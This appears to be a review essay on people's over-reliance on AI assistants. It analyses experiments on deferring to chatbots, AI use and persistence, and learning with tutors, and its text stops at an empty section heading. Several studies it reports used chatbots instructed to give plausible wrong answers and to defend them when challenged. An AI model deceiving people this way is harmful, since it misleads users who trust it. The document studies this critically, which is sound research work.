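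Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a better source can be the best policy. Their own results support this, because someone who always followed a chatbot that was right half the time would solve about 50% of the puzzles, slightly more than people did alone and with much less work. Participants also had no way of knowing about the hidden instructions, and most people's experience with ChatGPT would suggest it is right far more than half the time.

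The strongest counterargument is that these answers are easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, they cost $1.20 together, not $1.10. Anyone who did that sum could have kept the benefit of the right answers and avoided most of the harm from the wrong ones. Accepting a long legal analysis from the same chatbot might be more reasonable, because checking it could take hours, though a mistake might also do more harm.

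Deferring to the chatbot is harder to defend in the group with payment and feedback. Those people solved 64% of the puzzles when working alone, so always following the chatbot would have made them worse off, and the feedback showed them that it made mistakes. They still accepted 58% of its wrong answers. But they could consult it on at most six puzzles, so they had little chance to learn how unreliable it was.

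Following a usually reliable assistant can be a good policy, provided people check its answers when checking is easy and notice if it gets worse. An experiment in which half the assistant's answers are wrong from the start cannot test whether people would notice a decline.

### Asking about videos without watching them

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reliable assistant starts giving wrong answers. They had 917 people in the US and UK answer questions about online videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympics and the Titan submersible disaster. Each person answered three questions in each of three rounds. Some had videos of under a minute, and others had longer ones of up to five minutes. A control group had only the videos. Two other groups also had a chatbot, running Google's Gemini 3 Flash,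 that had processed the videos. For one of these groups, the chatbot secretly switched to plausible wrong answers in the last round.

With each round of good answers, more people asked the chatbot and skipped the video. The table shows how often they did so.

| Videos and chatbot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, helpful throughout | 22% | 38% | 42% |
| Short, deceptive in round 3 | 30% | 43% | 40% |
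| Long, helpful throughout | 37% | 50% | 59% |
| Long, deceptive in round 3 | 38% | 54% | 51% |

Boredom explains little of this rise, since the control group watched only slightly less by the end. Møller and colleagues see a growing risk of over-reliance, but people also had good reason to use the chatbot more, because it had been correct roughly 90% of the time or more in most of the early rounds.

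The next table shows accuracy for the long videos, worked out from the published differences.

| | Watched the part with the answer | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful AI | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive AI | 81% | 17% |

Watching seems to have protected people, but they chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem. Combining these figures with how many people watched in the last round gives an overall accuracy of roughly 75% without AI, 87% with the helpful chatbot and 40% with the deceptive one.

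Some people became suspicious. With short videos, 16% of answers in the deceptive round came from people who asked the chatbot and then watched the relevant part, compared with 8% when the chatbot stayed helpful. The chatbot also stopped saving people time on these videos. But average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group. It was also high among people without AI who had not watched the relevant part, so the chatbot was not the only source of misplaced confidence.

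This result is most relevant to deliberate tampering, because malfunctions don't typically take a chatbot from about 95% right to about 9% right without warning. An assistant that got slightly worse would do less damage per question, but people might take much longer to notice.

### Signs of over-reliance in logs

Planted errors only work in an experiment, because elsewhere nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. A log of clicks and keystrokes would be more practical if it could show who is over-relying. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recorded 77 people doing three tasks with a version of GPT-4 that gave planted misinformation and defended it when challenged. Participants ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the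 summary and the trip plan, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's work. For the rankings, it was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

The researchers cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences of actions. They found five patterns linked to the scores.

| Task | More over-reliance | Less over-reliance |
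|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Reading the task carefully at the start |
| Ranking | Going back to the chatbot for each item | Reading its answer once, then ranking alone |
| Article | Quick scrolling and long pastes | Small edits at precise places |
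| Ranking | A long pause, then follow-up questions to the chatbot | No matching pattern |

The last pattern, seen in nine people, is the most surprising because they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. One participant described arguing with the chatbot until it convinced them. Asking a chatbot to defend its answer is therefore a poor substitute for checking another source, at least when the chatbot has been instructed to stand by its mistakes.

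The evidence for the other patterns is weaker than it looks. Pasting whole paragraphs with planted errors almost guarantees that those errors end up in the finished work, so the behaviour and the score partly measure the same thing. The 15-minute limit may also have pushed people to copy. The researchers kept groups of sequences whose scores did not differ significantly between two sets of data, but when groups are small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the scores match. They also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

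Time without typing can be a good sign in activity logs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and changes code by itself. Some of its code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. When they succeeded, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they failed, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They also spent almost twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time went into fixing the defect. Gaze and heart measures did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

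A visible attempt to check was not enough either. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests, but many just reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. In 79% of the cases where participants failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

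### Remedies and what they cost

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance as well as measure it. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested this design and two others, which made people wait for the advice or request it. With these "cognitive forcing" designs, people followed wrong suggestions about nutrition less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Liu and colleagues add that cognitive forcing can lead people to reject good advice.

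Answering first also takes time on every question, including those the assistant gets right. Suppose it adds a minute per question and stops a person from accepting one in five of the assistant's wrong answers. If the assistant is wrong on 20 questions out of 100, the extra 100 minutes prevent four errors, or one every 25 minutes. If it is wrong on only two, preventing one error takes 250 minutes. That might be worth it for drug doses, but not for most everyday questions. As assistants improve, it makes more sense to ask people to answer first only when a mistake is likely or would be serious.

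Warnings are easy to add but seem to do little. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings work. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular system tends to fail was more promising. People also relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Most of the studies did not record whether people checked the answers, so it is often unclear why a remedy worked.

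Explaining a wrong answer can make it more persuasive. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, but only because people followed more of the right advice; they got no better at spotting wrong advice. Showing people that the AI's two separate verdicts disagreed did not help either. People followed the advice more when the verdicts agreed, although agreement did not predict whether the advice was right.

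Showing people their own failures may help more. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

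The extra care may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one where the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the drop may be partly chance.

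## Taking the assistant away after ten minutes

Counting the errors people accept from an assistant doesn't measure what they can do once it is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested that ability in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the US, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who studied activity logs. They released the paper in April 2026. It has since passed peer review, and they presented it in October at the Conference on Language Modeling, according to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation*. The figures below come from the revised October version.

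All three experiments followed the same plan. One group answered a series of questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while a control group answered them without AI. The first group then lost access to the assistant, and everyone answered three test questions unaided. People could skip any question. The solve rate is the share of test questions they got right, and the skip rate is the share they skipped. Skipped questions count as unsolved.

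| Test questions | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in skipping in Experiment 2 (*p* = .24). The researchers also report effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which compares the difference between two groups with the usual spread of scores within them:

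$$d = \frac{\text{mean after using AI} - \text{mean of control group}}{\text{standard deviation within groups}}$$

For the solve rate in Experiment 1, *d* was (0.57 − 0.74) / 0.38, or about −0.45. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person who had used AI would have done better than about 33% of the control group, instead of 50%. In Experiment 2, *d* was −0.20, which puts that person ahead of about 42%. Since the test had only three problems, the difference may be easier to understand as a number of problems. On average, people who had used AI solved about half a problem fewer than the control group in Experiment 1, and about a fifth of a problem fewer in Experiment 2.

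### Unequal exclusions in the first experiment

For Experiment 1, the researchers recruited 354 people through Prolific, a paid research website. Participants received $2.60 for about 13 minutes, whatever they scored. They first did 12 problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and getting harder. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The instructions said that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems but not which ones, so people didn't know when they would lose it.

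The researchers then excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with GPT-5 could easily solve three without knowing any arithmetic, so the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 with AI (3%). This removed most of the weakest participants from the control group but not from the AI group.

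The newsletter writer Health Nerd (2026), in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?*, calls the experiment "entirely useless" for this reason. A rough calculation supports the criticism. If the excluded people would have solved 10% of the test problems, including them would give averages of 56% for the AI group and 57% for the control group. At 25%, the averages would be 56% and 61%. The exclusions could account for most or nearly all of the 17-point gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated the gap, and designed the second experiment to avoid the problem.

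The Liu and colleagues project page still shows the first version's results for Experiment 1, with a control solve rate of 73% and a *d* of −0.42. The numbers have since changed too little to matter, but the wording has changed more noticeably. The page describes a "heavy cognitive cost" of using AI, whereas the October paper says that AI use "can come at a cognitive cost" and warns against generalising to all tasks.

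### What the second experiment fixed

In Experiment 2, all 667 new participants first did three easy fraction problems without AI. The researchers used this pretest to decide whom to exclude, before GPT-5 could affect anyone's score. They excluded 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group, which left 585 people.

The control group also had a sidebar, so that the screen would change in the same way for both groups. It showed worked solutions to the three pretest problems, which everyone had already seen, so it taught the control group nothing new. It disappeared before the test, just as GPT-5 did for the other group.

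The gap in solve rates returned, but it was only 6 points. That is the best estimate for fractions, though it is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from −0.36 (a moderate effect) to −0.03 (almost none). The difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

The instructions also gave the two groups different advice. They "highly encourage" the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and they encourage the AI group to use the AI and ask it for "hints, answers, or solutions". People in the control group were therefore more likely to have pen and paper in front of them when the test began, which helps with a problem like (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4). A fairer comparison would have given everyone the same advice from the start, or given both groups the pen-and-paper advice before the test.

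### Reading instead of arithmetic

Experiment 3 used questions in the style of the SAT. Each gave two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether bus lanes help commuters, and asked how one author would respond to the other. After one pretest question, 104 people answered five questions with GPT-5 and 97 answered them with a sidebar of general reading tips. Both groups then answered the last three questions without GPT-5 or the sidebar.

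The analysis covers 168 people, and the 13-point gap in solve rates is about twice as large as in Experiment 2. The gap in skipping is also clearer, but it depends on few people. A skip rate of 8% among 85 people means about 20 skipped questions, and the published spread of scores suggests that roughly a dozen people skipped them. Answers given in under five seconds also counted as skips, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. This rule is sensible, but some of the skips it counted came from people clicking through to the end.

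### What a skip measures

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that does not depend on ability. They reason that anyone willing to try would have entered something, since wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who has no idea how to divide fractions has little reason to guess, and with fixed pay, skipping was the quickest way to finish. A skip can therefore reflect low ability, low motivation or both. Recording how long people worked on a problem before giving up, especially one too hard for anyone to solve, would better separate persistence from ability.

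Because skipped problems count as unsolved, a fall in persistence alone could lower the solve rate. The published averages do not support Health Nerd's argument that skipping explains almost the whole effect in Experiment 3 and probably in Experiment 2 as well. The table makes the assumption most favourable to that argument, which is that people who had used AI could have solved all the extra problems they skipped.

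| | Gap in solve rate | Most that skipping could explain | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 17 points | 9 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 | 6 points | 3 | 3 |
| Experiment 3 | 13 points | 7 | 6 |

Skipping could explain at most about half of each gap. The rest comes from wrong answers, though some of these may have been guessed or rushed.

*Persistence Study Results*, a website that reuses the fraction problems with volunteers, reports skips separately from wrong answers. It also adds a short writing exercise about learning from mistakes, which half the participants do first. If the exercise reduces skipping, that would suggest skipping depends partly on motivation. The website describes the project as a demonstration, not a serious replication, and its volunteers are probably keener than paid survey participants.

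### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used GPT-5. The pretest figures here are calculated from each group's average change between the pretest and the test.

| Main use of GPT-5 | People | Solved in pretest | Solved in test | Skipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 (61%) | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 (27%) | 71% | 76% | 5% |
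| Did not use it | 37 (12%) | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst on the test and skipped the most questions. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Liu and colleagues conclude that persistence falls mainly among people who get direct solutions, but note that this comparison is not necessarily causal.

The researchers randomly assigned who had GPT-5, but people chose what to ask it. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would be more likely to ask for answers and to skip problems later. Someone who could add fractions but not handle a three-step problem might also ask for answers and then fail the test. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups did not differ significantly in the pretest. But the pretest had only three easy problems, so it could not be used to tell who would struggle with hard ones,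 and too few people skipped any of them to tell who was likely to give up.

The people who did not use GPT-5 solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although both groups had worked without AI. GPT-5 cannot have caused that 12-point difference, because 31 of the 37 non-users never sent it a message. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to solve the problems themselves. The gap between the control group and people who asked for answers was also 12 points, so self-selection could plausibly produce a gap of that size too. The non-users' high scores are better evidence of self-selection than of harm from handing over one's thinking, though The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* presents them as part of the evidence for that harm.

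Random assignment still allows an estimate of the effect on people who used GPT-5. If having it on the screen did nothing to the 12% who ignored it, the whole 6-point gap comes from the other 88%, so the effect on them was about 7 points (6 / 0.88). If hints also did no harm, the effect on people who asked for answers was about 10 points (6 / 0.61). But the experiment doesn't show that hints did no harm, because people who chose hints may have been more motivated and might have scored higher than 76% without GPT-5.

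The question about how people had used GPT-5 also came after the test, so someone who had just skipped all three problems may have been more willing to admit using it only for answers. To find out whether hints are better, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives hints or one that gives answers. A trial in school mathematics has come close to doing this.

### Why people did worse

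Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more. GPT-5's instant answers may have changed people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone felt harder than before. People who let GPT-5 do the work may also not have found out what they could do themselves. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers did not test either by measuring how long people expected a problem to take, how hard it felt or how able they thought they were.

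A simpler explanation is that the control group had more practice. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people improve at them with practice, and the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems alone. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, repeated an earlier problem exactly, and the second test problem contained the same sum in brackets. People in the control group had already solved the earlier problem, or had seen the correct solution after making a mistake, while many people in the AI group had only copied the answer.

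The experiments do not rule this out. The researchers emphasise that people who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on their own pretest. But the pretest had only one-step problems, while two of the three test problems needed several steps, so people who had not practised would be expected to score lower. As in the essay study, a third group that spent the time on something unrelated would show whether using GPT-5 did more harm than missing the practice.

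Practice is a less convincing explanation in Experiment 3, because answering five questions is unlikely to make an adult much better at reading. People could still learn from them how to approach this type of question.

The gap may also arise because people need a moment to switch from typing requests to solving problems. The control group had a matching sidebar that also disappeared, which rules out an effect of the screen changing. But that group did the same kind of work before and after, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of switching tasks. A much longer test would show whether the gap closes once people have settled into working alone.

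People may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. The sidebar hardly tests this explanation, because losing a panel of old solutions is a much smaller loss than losing a machine that answers every question. Health Nerd suggests that people would also make less effort after losing a calculator, and that nobody would conclude that calculators damage the brain. flyingpenguin's blog post *Skinner's AI* makes a similar argument from the psychology of rewards. If every request brings a reward and the rewards suddenly stop, people make less effort for a while, but this does not mean they have lost any ability. This is close to Liu and colleagues' own idea that people come to expect instant answers, and the disagreement is about whether to call the result an impairment.

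Low stakes alone cannot explain the gap, because both groups had the same fixed pay. But they may have widened it, since giving up out of boredom or irritation did not reduce anyone's pay. Someone taking a real exam would have a strong reason to attempt the last three questions even after losing a chatbot. Paying participants for each correct answer would show how much of the gap remains when they have a reason to try.

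Health Nerd also suspects that some of the control group secretly used ChatGPT in another window and kept using it during the test, while people in the AI group did not bother to open one. The researchers asked everyone not to do this but had no way to stop them. Secret use would explain the whole 6-point gap in Experiment 2 only if about one in five people in the control group got every test answer from ChatGPT and nobody in the AI group did. In Experiment 3, more than half of the control group would have had to do so. Cheating could therefore explain some of the result for fractions but is unlikely to explain the reading result.

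The second experiment largely rules out unequal exclusions, but people quitting partway through is a separate concern. The three experiments had 644 people in the AI groups and 578 in the control groups, and random assignment alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If the control groups were smaller partly because more people gave up on the unaided problems and left, those who remained would be unusually persistent.

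### How long the drop lasts

Liu and colleagues tested people only right after removing GPT-5, so they do not know whether the drop lasts for hours or days. The explanations predict different results for a longer study in which people would do another 20 problems alone and come back a week later.

| Main cause of the gap | After 20 more problems alone | A week later, without further practice |
|---|---|---|
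| Less practice | Smaller, as both groups practise | Still there, though people forget some of what they practised |
| Switching tasks or annoyance | Gone | Gone |
| Expecting instant answers | Smaller, if expectations adjust | Gone, unless the expectation has become a habit |

Most of these possibilities are mild. Two minutes of irritation does no lasting harm, and a person can make up ten minutes of missed practice in another ten. The paper's larger warning is that daily use could make people less persistent over months or years. That would happen only if the effect accumulated with each use, and a single session cannot show whether it does or whether people get used to switching between working with AI and working alone.

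A gap can last when people miss a lot of practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a chess training study in which the deficit from on-demand AI help remained weeks after the training ended. But those students were trying to learn chess, while Liu's participants were adults answering questions for about $3.

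## Learning with an assistant: school mathematics and a new programming library

Failing to acquire a skill is different from losing one, as these invented scores show.

| | Alone, before | During practice | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who practises with AI | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| Beginner who practises without AI | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Experienced worker who uses AI | 80 | 90 | 65 |

The beginner with AI learned something, but ended up 20 points behind the beginner without it. The experienced worker lost 15 points, which may be deskilling. Both AI users scored 90 during practice, so their practice scores didn't show either problem. A practice score depends on the assistant as well as the person, so someone who copied every answer from a perfect assistant would score 100 without knowing anything.

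*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about usage logs, which cover huge numbers of people but record how they use the skills they have, not whether they form new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a much smaller scale.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

One of the larger experiments is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which PNAS published in 2025. The detailed figures below are from an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at one Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

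The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running GPT-4 with instructions to tutor students and follow their requests. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the teachers' solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full solution.

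In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, GPT Base would typically give one. GPT Tutor would instead ask what the student had tried so far, and might then ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

| Average score, out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
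| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The published percentages are relative to the control group. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. Exam scores were 17% lower after GPT Base, a drop of 5.4 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10). For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points worse than the control group to 2 points better, so the guided tutor had no clear effect on exam scores, although it more than doubled practice scores.

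Press accounts sometimes leave out the difference between the two tools. FutureEd's *From the Field* says the experiment found that students who used AI to study mathematics learned less, but this was true only of students who used GPT Base.

### How much of the harm came from copying

GPT Base was often wrong. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They used these error rates to test whether its mistakes had misled students. If *L* is the share of its answers with a logical error and *A* the share with an arithmetic error, their estimates for GPT Base, in points compared with the control group, are

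$$\text{practice difference} = 36.2 - 44.8L - 49.2A$$

$$\text{exam difference} = -3.5 - 2.9L - 9.9A$$

At the average error rates (*L* = 0.42 and *A* = 0.08), these give about +13 points in practice and −5.5 in the exam, close to the main results. On a problem that GPT Base always solved correctly, the practice gain would be 36 points, about as large as with GPT Tutor. Much of GPT Tutor's advantage in practice therefore seems to come from having the correct solutions.

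Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse in the exam mainly because they had used GPT Base as a "crutch", not because it had taught them mistakes. Its logical errors had no significant effect on exam scores, and its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical ones did. High-school students who had read the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors, so they were probably copying. The chat records support this, since students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they learned to ask for help or offer their own attempts.

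Copying is a convincing explanation, but the estimates don't rule out a role for errors. The error terms account for about 2 of the 5.5 points in the exam equation. The remaining 3.5 points are not statistically distinguishable from either zero or the full effect.

Current models would solve nearly all of these problems. That would raise practice scores and remove any harm from wrong explanations, but it would also give students less reason to check an answer before copying it. Practice scores counted towards students' final grades, so copying was already a sensible way to get marks in 2023.

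Students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they had not. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high-achieving students were too optimistic. Students answered the survey at the end of each session, after the exam, so taking it had not corrected their impression. Their mistake is understandable, because a student who has practised with a chatbot cannot see how well she would have done with a textbook.

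GPT Base and GPT Tutor also reduced the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but not in the exam. A teacher who looked only at practice scores would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment does not show how much students remembered weeks later. Students in five class sessions did not use their assigned tool, for example because laptops arrived late. The main analysis counts those students in their assigned groups, which preserves the random assignment but may slightly understate the effects. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

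### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn at work usually have a job to finish as well. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. Half were randomly assigned an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Both groups had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The researchers had told them about the quiz beforehand, but had also asked them to work as fast as they could.

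People with AI finished in about 23 minutes and people without it in about 25, a difference that was not significant (*p* = .39). The true saving was probably somewhat larger, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, while everyone with AI finished. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI users were clearly faster. The researchers then added hints on ordinary Python syntax, because people without AI had been getting stuck on things unrelated to Trio. These hints removed one of the delays that an assistant would normally help with. Some people also spent as long as 11 minutes in total interacting with the assistant.

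Shen and Tamkin report that the AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz. That figure is a difference in percentage points, and the correct number may be 15. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group in its summary of the study, but the chart beside those figures shows the other group at about 65%. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower.

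The programmers' 17% is therefore not comparable with the 17% in the Turkish exam. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations for the programmers and about 0.19 for the students. The programmers' result is much less certain, though, because there were only 26 people in each group. A rough 95% confidence interval for their gap is 4 to 27 percentage points.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI got better at debugging because they had to fix more errors themselves. They encountered a median of three errors, compared with one for people with AI, and many more of the errors specific to Trio. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison between question types was not in the registered plan, and each type had only a few questions.

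The result is better described as slower learning than as an "erosion" of skills, the researchers' term, because the participants had never used Trio. The programmers judged their learning more accurately than the Turkish students did. Those with AI reported learning less than those without it, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

### Patterns of use

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

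| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
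| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. This might suggest that asking for explanations protects learning. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, calls the table "direct independent evidence" that the way people use AI determines what they learn.

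That goes too far, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking it to fix their code were also the slowest, so they may simply have been struggling. The gap in scores between the usage patterns is also suspiciously large. If quiz scores followed a bell curve with the spread the paper implies, the top and bottom halves of the AI users would average about 67% and 34%. The six patterns separate people at least that sharply, but usage is unlikely to explain nearly all the variation in scores. The patterns probably fit these 24 people better than they would fit a new group.

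Whether people pasted the assistant's code or typed it out by hand seems to have mattered less. Nine pasted it and nine typed it. Typing took longer, but the two groups had similar quiz scores, so spending more time with the code was not enough to learn from it, at least in this small comparison.

### Repairing a program after the AI is gone

A quiz on a library doesn't closely resemble programmers' work, which includes fixing existing programs. Sankaranarayanan tested this with 78 novices in the US who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a site where students choose courses. One group worked without AI, and a second had unrestricted use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose code they could insert with one click.

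A third group used the same model but had to explain each large piece of code before they could add it to the program. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and blocked the code until the score was at least 3. If the score was lower, GPT-4o generated guiding questions. People needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and put a bug into each program by removing the code that waited for the server to confirm an enrolment and reversed the enrolment if it failed. A course would therefore appear on the student's list and vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

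| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the program | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Minutes spent building it | 88 | 48 | 65 |
| Failed to repair the bug | 8 of 26 (31%) | 20 of 26 (77%) | 10 of 26 (38%) |

The paper rounds the last figure up to 39%. The difference between the two AI groups is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few people. The two groups' programs were about equally good while AI was available.

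It is less clear what people learned from the explanations. Under the standard prompt, they had to explain how the code "handles state updates", meaning how it keeps track of changes such as a new enrolment. That was the part of the program the bug later broke. One sample explanation used to calibrate the scores described how the code waits for the database before updating the list of courses. People in this group had therefore practised something very close to the test. Among those who fixed the bug, 64% said the required explanations were the only reason they knew where to look. A bug in the login page would have been a better test of whether they understood the whole program.

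Sankaranarayanan also credits the explanations alone for the difference, because both groups had the same model and the same task. But the group that had to explain its code also spent 16 minutes longer on the program, which may have contributed to the difference. The comparison between ChatGPT and web search had the same problem.

The comparison with people who had no AI is harder to interpret because they had written their code themselves. They also probably had less of it to search, since they had completed only 42% of the requirements when time ran out.

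Sankaranarayanan sums up the results as "epistemic debt", which he calculates as

$$\text{debt} = \text{average program score} - \text{percentage of people who repaired the bug}$$

The formula gives a "debt" of 69.3 points for unrestricted AI, 27.6 with required explanations and −4.0 without AI. These figures are less precise than they look, because the formula subtracts a percentage of people from an average score. An easier bug would have reduced the "debt" in every group without changing what anyone understood.

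*AI literacy over tool design* (2026) reports a pilot in programming education where students did equally well on assignments with a restricted assistant and with open access to AI. The restricted version made students more confident and more aware of how much they relied on AI. The strongest students had their own rules for when to use AI and understood how it worked, neither of which the course had taught. However, good work on assignments done with AI is weak evidence of learning. Sankaranarayanan's two AI groups also performed similarly until they had to work without AI.

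### When people learned more with AI

The clearest workplace evidence in AI's favour comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied agents whose software suggested replies to customers. Access to the suggestions helped agents resolve 15% more problems on average. During software outages, agents who had been using the suggestions kept some of their gains, which suggests they had learned from the replies and not just passed them on.

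Outages are a useful test because they remove the assistant from people doing their normal jobs, often after they have used it for much longer than they would in a laboratory. However, outages are not randomised, and the calls or chats that arrive during one may differ from the usual ones. The result also concerns agents who could already do the job. They had to deal with the customer whether or not the software made a suggestion, and could see how the customer reacted.

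Some trials in education also found clear gains. Contractor and Reyes found that students learned more when they could use ordinary ChatGPT, and they compare this result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. GPT Base was among the losses, at −0.19. Teacher-guided practice with a chatbot produced gains of 0.21 to 0.26, and a tutor based on the course text produced a gain of 0.34.

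In other cases, the AI writes the teaching material or leads the lesson. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people studied mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Average learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help. The gains with ChatGPT's hints and with human tutors' hints were not significantly different. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) reports benefits when GPT-4 led interactive homework sessions for high-school students learning English.

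### Why the results differ

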